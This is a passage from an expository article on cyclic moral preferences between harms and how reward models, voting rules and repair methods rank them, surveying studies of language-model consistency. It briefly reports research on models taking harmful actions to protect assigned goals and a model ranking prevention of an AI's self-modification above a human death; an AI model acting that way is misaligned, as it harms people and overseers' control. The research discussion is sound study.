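This is because, at the best fit, the model's average predicted chance that a harm is the worse one in a comparison equals the actual average in the data. A harm with a lower score has a higher predicted chance of being the worse one, whatever it is compared with, so ranking the harms by score must give the same order as ranking them by how often they were judged worse on average.

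The fit ranks the flu worst because the headaches are the only harm that most annotators judge worse than the flu. The headaches still rank below the flu because a large majority judges the death worse than the headaches, which pulls down the headaches' average. That same comparison raises the death's average so much that the death ranks as worse than the lost legs, although 80% of annotators say the opposite. The fit overrides three of the ten majorities. Ranking the harms in order from E down to A would have overridden only one.

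Borda counts also make the order of two options depend on which other options are in the data. If the developer removes only the headaches, the averages become 80% for the flu, 60% for the broken legs, 40% for the lost legs and 20% for the death. The death now ranks as less bad than the lost legs, so the model would sacrifice one life to save a hundred people's legs, a choice it would not make with the headaches included.

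The theorem holds only if the frequencies are equal. In the cycle-only mix, the lost legs, the broken legs and the flu all average 50%, but the fitted model scores them differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators can gain by misreporting their judgements under this rule. On the ladder, an annotator who wants the headaches to rank worst has a reason to deny that the flu is worse than the three harms above it, even if they believe it is. If one annotator in twenty switched those three answers, the flu's average would drop to just over 61% and the headaches would rank worst.

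They also prove that no method can always rank outcomes by people's average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which outcome someone thinks is worse, but not by how much, so someone who finds the death monstrous counts the same as someone who thinks it slightly worse than the headaches.

Their experiment gives some evidence that the mix of comparisons matters in real reward models. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged one half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%.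 They didn't test for cycles, and the two groups of annotators were answering different questions. But the results do show that changing the mix of training data can greatly change how a reward model scores harmful answers relative to safe ones.

Training on majority labels, which Xiao and colleagues recommend, changes the ladder's ranking again because it orders the harms by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule). In the all-pairs mix, the flu and the headaches each beat three others and tie for worst, while the death and the lost legs each beat one and tie for least bad. In the cycle-only mix, every harm wins once and loses once, so all five tie.

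### The cycle sum

Ties and reversals result from a more general mismatch between scalar rewards and the annotators' percentages. Differences between scores add up to zero around a closed chain of comparisons, so a scalar reward can reproduce the percentages exactly only if the cycle sum, the total of the log-odds around the chain, is also zero.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, also proves the converse, that exact scores exist whenever every cycle sum is zero, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the options and no percentage is 0 or 100. The scores are unique up to a constant added to all of them. On the ladder, the cycle sum is 4 log 4 + log 9, or about 7.7.

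A cycle sum can differ from zero even if the majorities form a consistent ranking. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer response x to y, 60% prefer x to z, and 95% prefer y to z. The majorities rank x first, y second and z last. But the cycle sum is 2.7, and if annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the fit ranks y first. Because y beats z so often, its average win rate is 70%, compared with 57.5% for x.

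Xing gives a similar example and suggests where such numbers come from. An evenly split vote can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better but annotators find the difference hard to notice. A reward model treats both cases as a small difference in value. If annotators gave the same limited attention to every pair, this would only shrink all the scores by the same factor. But if some differences are easier to see than others, the cycle sums are generally no longer zero, and the fitted model can rank two responses in the wrong order even though the majority was right about every pair.

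This could affect comparisons of harm, since annotators may notice differences in severity more easily than differences between very large numbers of people. The scores would then reflect which differences annotators notice as well as what they value.

Xing tested for a real effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The log-odds contained a cyclic part larger than sampling noise could explain, so no single score per language model can reproduce the votes. This result doesn't establish that the majorities formed a cycle, and it can't establish that uneven attention was the cause, because Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate attention from value. The votes also concern the quality of chatbots, not harms.

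### The cost of a three-way cycle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures how badly a scalar reward fits by its excess training loss, which is the model's average loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows exactly what percentage of annotators give each answer. Even the ideal predictor has some loss, because it can't know how an individual annotator will answer.

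Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each majority has log-odds of log 2, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Because the preferences are symmetric across the three responses, the best fit gives them all the same score and every comparison a probability of ½.

The loss per comparison is then log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The ideal predictor's loss is

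−⅔ log ⅔ − ⅓ log ⅓ ≈ 0.637

The cycle therefore adds about 0.057 nats per comparison to the model's loss. Despite this seemingly small increase, the model has learned nothing and guesses at random, whereas the ideal predictor would be right two times in three.

The same measure is misleading for the ladder. The cycle-only fit has an excess loss of 0.22 nats per comparison, barely below the 0.23 of a model that gives all five harms the same score. The all-pairs fit has 0.16 and the mostly-steps fit only 0.09, so the mostly-steps fit looks like the best of the three. But on the question about the death and the headaches, its excess loss is 3.0 nats, because it gives a 97% probability to the answer that 90% of annotators rejected. That question makes up only one comparison in 41, so the average stays low despite the failure. To find such failures, a developer has to check the loss for each kind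 of pair separately.

### What the network can tell apart

These calculations let each harm have its own score. A real reward model computes the score from the network's internal state, also called an embedding, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average of D(p ‖ p̃) + average of D(p̃ ‖ q)

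D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p is the annotators' percentage for a pair, and q is the model's. p̃ is the average of p over all pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from this one.

They call the first average the embedding loss. It measures the loss from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, is the loss that remains because no set of scores can reproduce the averaged percentages.

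In the three-way cycle, the same 0.057 can appear as either embedding loss or agreement cost. If the embedding merges the first and third responses, the merged pair beats the second response in two thirds of one set of comparisons and one third of the other, an average of ½. This leaves no cycle, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057. If the embedding separates all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057.

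Something similar happens if the network can only tell serious harms (the death, the lost legs and the broken legs) from mild ones (the flu and the headaches). Two groups can't form a cycle, so the ladder's cycle disappears. In the all-pairs mix, annotators call the serious harm worse in an average of 32% of comparisons between the groups. The model therefore gives a 32% probability that the death is worse than the headaches, close to the 30% it gave when it could tell all five harms apart. It still contradicts the 90% majority that calls the death worse, but checking the two groups for cycles wouldn't reveal this.

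Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. P is the chance that three randomly chosen responses form a cycle in which every majority, as represented in the embedding, exceeds ½ by at least a chosen margin. Each cycle's weight is the value of p̃(1 − p̃) for its most lopsided pair. ℓ is the log-odds of the smallest qualifying majority. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities are no more extreme than the averaged percentages.

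For the three-way cycle with a fully detailed embedding, the lower bound is about 0.018 nats per comparison, roughly a third of the true excess loss. Their upper bound is much closer, at 0.060. It equals one eighth of the average squared log-odds that scores can't explain. Xing uses a rule with the same factor, which predicts the excess loss on the Chatbot Arena votes to within about ten per cent.

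As an embedding becomes more detailed, e can only fall or stay the same. The guaranteed minimum for P moves in the opposite direction, because a cycle among responses can be detected only if the embedding distinguishes them. Dong and colleagues conclude that a more detailed embedding reduces e but tends to raise P, and that the best level of detail depends on the data.

This was tested on synthetic data and three real datasets of human judgements: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations). Pretrained language models supplied the embeddings. In every case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding became more detailed. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

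The account of how the two parts move is convincing, but the claim about the middle needs qualifying. If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, the last layer can ignore the extra detail and reproduce the coarser model's scores, so the best achievable total can't go up. A rise must come from the fitting, for instance because training stops before it reaches the best scores. In their tests of DPO, Dong and colleagues kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group of responses, so the model could not adapt. Extra detail may well do harm in practice, since real training is imperfect too, but cyclic preferences alone don't make a simpler representation better.

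The agreement cost also isn't a count of cycles, since the responses x, y and z would add to it even though their majorities form a ranking. On Jester and Sushi, each person's choices come from ratings or a ranked list, so the agreement cost must come from pooling different people's choices. None of the three datasets contains comparisons between harms that differ in severity and in the number of people affected.

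Repeated training may not help either. In another experiment on the invented data, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting a reward and shifting the responses towards those with high scores, and the total excess loss rose over ten rounds. They prove that this procedure is not guaranteed to reduce either the embedding error or the chance of meeting a cycle. Each shift changes which responses appear together, so the reward model affects which comparisons determine its next scores.

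### Close scores

In a toy experiment, a small neural network learned to score a list of items from pairwise choices. It recovered the right order even when about one choice in ten was random. When some of the choices formed a loop, it still produced a reasonable overall ranking, but it moved the scores of the items around the loop closer together.

The experimenter saw this as a possible advantage. If people can't reliably say which of two things is better, perhaps the two are about equally good and their scores should be close. This seems right when a loop comes from careless answers about similar items.

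Readers objected that the network was unnecessary, since a table with one adjustable score per item would give the same kind of result for so short a list. They also objected that a single scale may be the wrong response to badly inconsistent preferences, and that an AI system might do better to point out the contradiction and ask people to resolve it. They also discussed removing a loop by declaring its items equal, which avoids an arbitrary choice of which preference to reverse but discards all of the preferences in the loop.

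The ladder makes that last objection hard to dismiss. In the cycle-only mix, the scores of the death and the headaches differ by only 0.3, about the same as for two responses that split annotators 58 to 42, yet nine out of ten annotators had a clear opinion about them. Anyone who saw the scores without the original percentages would wrongly conclude that people were nearly indifferent between one death and 100 million headaches.

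## What tests find in language models and reward models

Researchers have looked for cycles mainly in language models, by presenting two options at a time and asking which is better or worse. Few of these experiments compare harms, and hardly any vary the number of people affected. But they show how consistent language models are on other questions and which methods would find a cycle like the ladder's.

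### The triad test

The usual test draws three items at random and checks whether the judgements about them form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Three pairs with two possible answers each give eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so a judge that flips a coin for every pair will produce a cycle in a quarter of triads on average.

The method is older than language models. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a paper on how language models set priorities, traces it to Kendall and Smith, who counted cyclic triads to measure how reliable a judge was. Their coefficient of consistency, for d cyclic triads among an odd number n of items, is

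ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n)

It is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible.

A tester who has an answer for every pair can calculate d from the number of items that each item is worse than. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item is worse than both of the others. An item that is worse than w others is therefore the worst member of w(w − 1)/2 triads, and the sum over all items is the number of triads without a cycle. In the majority answers to the ladder's ten pairs, the headaches and the flu are each worse than three other harms, the broken legs are worse than two, and the lost legs and the death are each worse than one. That gives 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 triads without a cycle, out of ten. The other three are cyclic, so d is 3 and ζ is only 0.4. All three cyclic triads contain both the death and the headaches.

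### Cycle rates in 23 language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the triad test on 23 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they gave the model two outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They usually collected ten answers to each prompt, with the options in both orders, and pooled the answers into one probability per pair.

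The share of cyclic triads fell sharply as the models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. By this measure, the best models of early 2025 were very consistent.

It is less clear how hard the test was. A triad drawn from such a mixed list might contain a kayak, ten dollars and the asteroid, which leaves little room for inconsistency. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some, favouring pairs of outcomes with similar estimated values. The appendix that should explain how they drew the triads doesn't, and the models may not have answered questions about all three pairs in each triad.

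### What a low rate can hide

A low rate of cyclic triads is compatible with a firmly held cycle. Suppose a ladder has n harms, and a judge always calls the milder, more widespread harm worse, except that the harm at the top is worse than the one at the bottom. Only triads that contain both ends are cyclic, and there are n − 2 of them. The total number of triads is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, so the cyclic share is

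6 / (n(n − 1))

| Harms on the ladder | Cyclic triads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 25 | 23 of 2,300 | 1% |
| 50 | 48 of 19,600 | 0.24% |

With five harms, the judge looks less consistent than one that flips coins. With 25, the same view makes 1% of triads cyclic and gives a ζ of 0.96. A tester who drew 100 random triads from the ladder of 50 would have a 78% chance of finding no cycle. If the death and the headaches were two of 500 outcomes, and the judge ranked the other 498 consistently between them, only about one triad in 41,600 would be cyclic.

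Broader cyclic views are easier to detect. If a judge considers each of the three gravest harms on the 25-harm ladder worse than each of the three mildest, more than 7% of triads are cyclic. A rate below 1% on such a ladder would be evidence against most versions of limited aggregation, but not against one that applies only to the extremes.

Checking how well a single ranking fits the answers has the same weakness. On the 25-harm ladder, a ranking from bottom to top is 99.7% accurate because it gets only one of the 300 pairs wrong, the comparison between the two ends. A tester who has the ladder in mind can avoid the problem by asking about the 24 steps and the two ends. Those 25 questions will reveal this cycle unless there are slips in the answers.

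### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each outcome. They used a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the higher mean is always the more likely choice, so the fitted majorities can't form a cycle. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

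One set of outcomes does vary numbers of people. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Setting the utilities of lives in two countries equal gives an exchange rate between them. For GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. This result is disturbing, but it doesn't test consistency across harms of different severity, because it compares lives only with other lives.

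Applying the method to harms of different severity would assume an answer to the spectrum argument. A logarithm has no upper limit, and every tenfold increase in number changes the utility by the same amount. If the gap in utility between one headache and one death equalled eight tenfold increases, 100 million headaches would be as bad as one death, and a billion would be worse. Someone who holds limited aggregation would need a curve for headaches that levels off before they become as bad as one death. Mazeika and colleagues dropped items that fitted the logarithmic curve badly, so a harm with such a curve could be missing from their results.

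The fitted exchange rates also can't reveal the inconsistency that Schwarzinger and colleagues found in people, whose ratio between outcomes A and C didn't equal their A-to-B ratio multiplied by their B-to-C ratio. All the fitted rates come from the same set of curves, so they are consistent with one another even if the model's answers weren't.

### Whole sets of moral choices

A tester can check whether all the answers in a set fit one ranking, instead of counting triads. Wasson and colleagues did this for five language models, using the seven moral principles from the earlier experiment with people. The researchers wrote a question for each of the 21 pairs of principles, at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gives 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

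A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When a model had to name the worse situation, the researchers read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" instead of asking it to answer repeatedly. This only works before a model has started reasoning, so all five models ran with reasoning switched off. The method also excluded Claude, because Anthropic doesn't make these probabilities available.

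| Model | Sets with a consistent majority order | Sets where every pair has at least 90% support | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The answers are far from random, since coin flips would produce a consistent order in only 0.24% of sets. But 24 of the 60 sets contain a majority cycle, and only GPT-5.2 often applied a ranking decisively.

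Much of the difference between these results and the much better ones of Mazeika and colleagues comes from the method. In the test Wasson and colleagues used, one cyclic triad is enough to fail a set of 35, and most of the sets that failed had only one or two. They list 39 cyclic triads among the 2,100 in the 60 sets, so a triad test on the same answers would have found a cycle rate of just under 2% overall and 0.5% for GPT-5.2.

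### Reversing the order

When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two situations, the ranking changed, or different triads made it inconsistent, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In eight of the 30, one order gave a consistent ranking and the other didn't.

Grok's fourth set includes a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel on purpose, and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. When the seven situations were in their original order, Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst. When the order was reversed, Grok ranked it sixth, below the bake sale.

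Some of these reversals may come from a preference for situations in a certain position in the prompt. Llama 4's two rankings at the fifth level of severity are almost exact opposites, with only two neighbouring principles out of place. A model that always picked the first situation would produce exactly opposite rankings if the experimenters had built their pairs from one fixed list. It would also pass the test for a consistent majority order both times without comparing the situations.

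Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects more charitably, suggesting that a model may always answer "A" because it has no preference and the prompt forces a choice. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Averaging over the two orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities predict choices better after this averaging.

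The example with the car is convincing because the order matters only where the two options are about equally attractive. The better fit is weaker evidence because averaging removes a preference for one position, whatever caused it. Indifference also doesn't explain Grok's answers very well. On a five-point scale of wrongness, human raters gave the squirrel 3.2 and the bake sale 1.9, so a model with no preference between them would have odd values.

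Averaging sets of answers before testing them can also make inconsistent answers pass this test, which is why four of the five models looked consistent after Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets. Averaging can't make consistent answers fail. If each set fits a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture.

Averaging can create majority cycles as well as hide them. Wasson and colleagues give an example with three items. In one set of answers, the probabilities that x is worse than y, y worse than z, and x worse than z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the ranking x, y, z from worst to least bad. In another, they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which x is worse than y, y is worse than z, and z is worse than x. Mazeika and colleagues' cycle rates come from answers pooled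 over both orders of the options, so they may not describe the choices a model makes when asked a question only once.

None of this tests the ladder, because Wasson and colleagues didn't vary the number of people affected. Severity varied between sets but only slightly within each one, so the models never compared a grave harm with a mild one. Even the gravest set contains nothing close to a death. In five of the six sets, the example of physical harm involves animals, and in the sixth a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler.

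### The task around the question

A model's values can also change with the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions. The models could reason briefly before they chose.

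The overall order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Human life was one of the less stable categories. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation between two contexts' rankings of the life outcomes fell to 0.42. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions in the video script and in none in the other contexts.

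Trhlik and colleagues also compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This exaggerates the typical change because it compares the two most extreme contexts, whereas the average difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. The 2.47 figure also compares utilities measured from an outcome called "no change", so it doesn't mean that a model would accept 2.47 times as many deaths. Context still mattered more than paraphrasing in their companion experiment on countries. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly changed the choices in 37% of comparisons, and paraphrasing did so in 10%.

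A model's answers could be perfectly consistent within each context and still form a cycle across contexts. Suppose it adds up all harms in a news article, follows limited aggregation in a school essay, and puts death first in a Reddit post. Pooling its answers would produce the same cycle as pooling the three consistent annotators' answers. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each context, so their main results can't show how often this happens.

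### Comparisons between harms

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) is about a different topic but contains the closest thing to a scale of harms. To measure how a language model ranks harms by severity, Jaipersaud and Creager prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to compare every pair of 22 harmful actions, using five wordings of the question and both orders of each pair. The actions range from making someone wait ten extra minutes for an online service to causing 100 deaths.

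A Bradley–Terry scale fitted to these answers matched the model's choice for 98% of the 231 pairs and predicted 96% of held-out pairs. Leaving out any one wording barely changed the ranking.

These figures measure fit and don't count cycles. A reversal between the two ends of the scale would affect only one pair, so the figures alone couldn't rule it out. But Jaipersaud and Creager also report that the exceptions lie between harms with similar scores, so the model didn't reverse the ends. This suggests that a language model can rank harms of very different severity consistently. It can't show how the model trades severity against the number of people affected, because only one of the 22 descriptions mentions a large group of victims, and that harm is also among the most serious.

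Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) varied the number of people harmed but not the severity of the harm. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, they gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of one to five people. The models' reasoning appealed more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, when the groups differed in size, and more to duties and fairness when the groups were equal. This resembles Temkin's idea that the relevant considerations depend on which options someone compares, though part of the change is automatic, because the number of lives can't favour either of two equal groups.

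*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten fairly small models on 90 dilemmas and found that they followed rules such as "avoid killing" more reliably than instructions to minimise total harm. A model that does this might add up harms in some comparisons and apply a rule in others. That could close the ladder's cycle, but neither paper tests whether it does.

### Language models as judges

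Developers often use language models instead of human annotators to compare two answers. Research on these judges reports a lot of intransitivity, but much of it isn't cyclic. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a set of responses as inconsistent if it contains a cycle or if the judge declares x equal to y and y equal to z but not x equal to z. Fixed scores can produce the second pattern. If three responses score 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the judge declares a tie whenever two scores differ by less than 1, then both neighbouring pairs tie but the outer pair doesn't.

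*TrustJudge* reports the share of all sets of k responses that contain at least one violation. This share grows with k even when the judge's answers stay the same. On the 25-harm ladder with reversed ends, for example, it is 1% for sets of three and 3.3% for sets of five.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites research that attributes 85–90% of the reported violations to ties and finds that more capable judges aren't always more consistent. It also argues that inconsistency comes mostly from pairs of answers that are similar in quality, where even a well-calibrated judge would often be inconsistent. A judge that picks at random between three equally good answers is correctly uncertain, but its choices will sometimes form a cycle.

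The ladder's cycle, by contrast, depends on the comparison between the two harms that are furthest apart, and 90% of annotators agree on that comparison. A developer can therefore learn little about whether judges would complete the cycle from evidence that they are inconsistent about near-equal answers. If the ladder's steps are very small, though, neighbouring harms are also nearly equal, and a judge might choose between some of them almost at random.

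Research on search engines is closer to this question, because a document can be relevant to a query in several ways, much as a harm can be bad because it is severe or because it affects many people. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) reports that judgements about queries of this kind are often intransitive. Intransitivity is also more common with smaller models and subjective tasks.

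Comparing every item with one reference item saves time, but if the judges are intransitive, the ranking can depend on which reference is used. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes this problem in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares language models with a baseline model. In the ladder, changing the reference reverses the order of the death and the lost legs. If annotators compare each harm only with the death, 80% call the lost legs worse, so the death ranks below the lost legs. If they compare each harm only with the headaches, 90% call the death worse than the headaches but only 20% call the lost legs worse, so the death ranks far above the lost legs.

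An overall cycle rate can also hide a few topics on which a judge is very inconsistent. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) therefore measures cycles separately for each document. A test on harms could do the same for each ladder, so that averaging over hundreds of easy comparisons doesn't hide a cycle between deaths and headaches.

### A direct test of reward models

None of these experiments tests a reward model, and no published experiment appears to have tested one by varying severity and number together. The triad test would be useless for a scalar reward model, because the model's scores for fixed responses to one prompt always form a ranking.

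A better test could combine each of the ladder's five severities, from death to an hour's headache, with each of its five numbers of people, from one to 100 million. This gives a grid of 25 harms, with the ladder along the diagonal. The tester would describe each harm as the only downside of a plan, submit all the plans as responses to the same prompt, and record their scores.

The 25 harms make 300 pairs. In 200 of these, one harm is at least as bad as the other in both severity and number, and worse in at least one. On nearly every moral view that harm is worse overall, so it should get the lower score (Taurek's view is an exception where only the number differs). If a model scores a million broken legs higher than a hundred, it either isn't using the numbers or is responding to something else in the text, and its answers to harder questions would mean little.

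The remaining 100 pairs, in which one harm is more severe and the other affects more people, show how the model weighs severity against the number of people affected. The scores along the diagonal show which of the ladder's five majority answers the model contradicts and whether it scores the death or the headaches lower.

To look for actual cycles, the tester has to put each pair of harms in its own prompt, ask which is worse, and score both verdicts. A scalar model can be cyclic in this test, and its verdicts may also disagree with its scores for the plans. The five questions on the ladder need the most attention. A large cycle sum in the gaps between the verdicts' scores would show that the scores don't come from one fixed badness per harm. If all five gaps went in the same direction, the verdicts would form a cycle.

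Each harm needs several wordings, since rewording can change a reward model's scores a lot. With five wordings and both orders, the 300 pairs make 3,000 prompts and 6,000 scores, which take little compute. A cycle that appears in only one of the five wordings is probably an accident. The tester should also vary the scenario. Some prompts should ask which harm to prevent instead of which is worse, because Kamm's view allows different answers to the two questions.

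The test needs checking on judges whose answers the tester already knows. One such judge could be a program that follows the grading rule from the discussion of transitivity, which compares products of grade and number unless the grades are far apart. This program gets all 200 of the easy pairs right and produces the full cycle on the ladder. Only 30 of the grid's 2,300 triads (1.3%) are cyclic, so a test that sampled triads at random could easily miss them. A second program, which always compares the products, should produce no cycles.

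People should answer the same questions, because a reward model's scores can't show whether its annotators' preferences were cyclic. If their answers split as on the ladder, the five majority shares (four of 80% and one of 90%) add up to 4.1. Annotators who are each consistent but disagree with one another can produce a total of at most 4. With about 300 independent answers per question, 4.1 is two standard errors above that limit. The researchers could then train small reward models on these answers in different proportions and check whether the ranking of the death and the headaches flips where the Bradley–Terry calculation predicts. A real network shares features between texts and its training may stop early, so the ranking might flip somewhere else.

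## Methods for removing cycles and what each decides

A developer who finds a cycle in preference data can either leave it in and accept the ranking that the Bradley–Terry fit produces, or deliberately repair the data or the scores. Most repair methods come from statistics and voting theory, where they are used to rank films, sports teams or candidates, but using them to rank harms means deciding moral questions.

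The results on the ladder depend on which pairs the annotators compared, so each method needs two tests, one using only the five pairs in the cycle and one using all ten pairs. In nine of the ten pairs, 80% of annotators call the milder, more widespread harm worse. In the tenth, 90% call A (one death) worse than E (100 million headaches). Annotators compare every pair in a test equally often unless the text says otherwise.

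### Reversing as few judgements as possible

A graph of the majority judgements has an arrow from one harm to another whenever the majority calls the first one worse. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. The most direct repair is to find the smallest such set and reverse its arrows. If some majorities are larger than others, the developer can instead look for the set whose judgements have the smallest total lead in votes.

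If only the five pairs in the cycle are considered, reversing one of them removes the cycle. Per 100 answers, each of the four steps has a lead of 60 votes, and the direct comparison of the death with the headaches has a lead of 80. Reversing a step therefore overrides a smaller lead than reversing the direct comparison, but the four steps are tied.

| Judgement reversed | Ranking, worst first | Least bad |
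|---|---|---|
| B worse than A | A, E, D, C, B | 100 lost legs |
| C worse than B | B, A, E, D, C | 10,000 broken legs |
| D worse than C | C, B, A, E, D | 1 million cases of flu |
| E worse than D | D, C, B, A, E | 100 million headaches |

If an official uses software to pick the least bad plan, the tie-break determines which harm happens. Each ranking also matches a moral view with a threshold, which falls just below death, the lost leg, the broken leg or flu respectively. The software might choose among these views according to the order in which someone typed in the harms.

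With all ten pairs, the tie disappears. Every cycle includes the judgement that the death is worse than the headaches, so reversing that judgement removes them all, with a penalty of 80 votes. Keeping it would require at least three other reversals, with a penalty of 180 votes, because each of the three harms in between is judged worse than the death and less bad than the headaches, and one of those two judgements would have to be reversed for each harm. The method therefore overrules the largest majority in the data and ranks the headaches worst and the death least bad. This ranking agrees with 73% of all answers.

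The result depends on the developer's choice of harms. On a ladder of n harms with the same pattern of answers, keeping the judgement about the two ends requires n − 2 other reversals. With 25 harms that is 23, so the judgement would be reversed even if every annotator agreed with it. A utilitarian could say that the extra comparisons are extra evidence that headaches add up. Someone who holds the cyclic view accepts all of those comparisons and still thinks the death is worse. Asking about the two ends more often makes it harder to reverse the judgement about them. If annotators compare the death with the headaches more than 2.25 times as often as any other pair, reversing that judgement would lose more than 180 votes, so it is kept.

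### Shortcuts and random errors

Finding the smallest feedback arc set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it quickly for large sets of harms. A computer can try all 120 possible rankings of five harms, but a grid of 25 harms has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings, which is too many to try.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, use a shortcut from 1993 to repair the verdicts of a language model that judges responses in pairs. Translated to harms, it builds the ranking as follows:

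1. Put any harm that no remaining harm is worse than at the front.
2. Put any harm that is not worse than any remaining harm at the back.
3. If neither kind exists, take the harm with the largest difference between the number of remaining harms it is worse than and the number that are worse than it, and put it next at the front.
4. Repeat until no harms remain, then discard the judgements that contradict the ranking.

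In the full set of ten pairs, the flu and the headaches tie at step 3, since each is worse than three harms and less bad than one. If the software takes the headaches first, it finds the best ranking, which discards one judgement. If it breaks every tie alphabetically, it ranks the harms D, C, A, E, B. This ranking discards three judgements and makes the hundred lost legs, instead of the death, the least bad harm.

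One argument for removing cycles is that they come mostly from random error. The ranking with the fewest disagreements, called the Kemeny ranking in voting theory, is the maximum likelihood estimate under a model in which people's rankings scatter around one correct ranking. In one test, several language models compared four responses to each prompt, and cycles appeared in 5.0% of these sets for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets, so these models are mostly consistent, and many of their cycles are plausibly random errors.

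They also trained language models on the repaired verdicts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.9, compared with 52.0 after training on Elo scores, which average over the conflicts. Both figures have an uncertainty of 1.1, so the difference could be chance, although the repaired version also had the best average rank across seven measures. The experiment modestly supports treating a judge's cycles as noise when the task is to write better answers. It has little bearing on a judgement that 90% of people share, and the argument about random error explicitly concerns evaluations along a single dimension, whereas the ladder has two.

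Cycles can arise without any error when people judge along several dimensions. Huang and colleagues built some from a dataset that rates responses on four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. They chose three responses so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third. Every verdict correctly follows the ratings, so a repair that reverses one would add an error to the data.

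### Separating scores from cycles

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposes using the Hodge decomposition to split a set of pairwise judgements into a part that comes from scores and a part that consists only of cycles.

Let Y(i, j) be the log-odds that annotators call harm i worse than harm j, so that Y(j, i) = −Y(i, j). If the judgements come entirely from scores, then

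Y(i, j) = r(j) − r(i)

for every pair, since the worse harm has the lower score. Jiang and colleagues call a pattern of this form a gradient, by analogy with the slope of a hill, which depends only on heights. The curl of three harms is the cycle sum around them:

curl(i, j, k) = Y(i, j) + Y(j, k) + Y(k, i)

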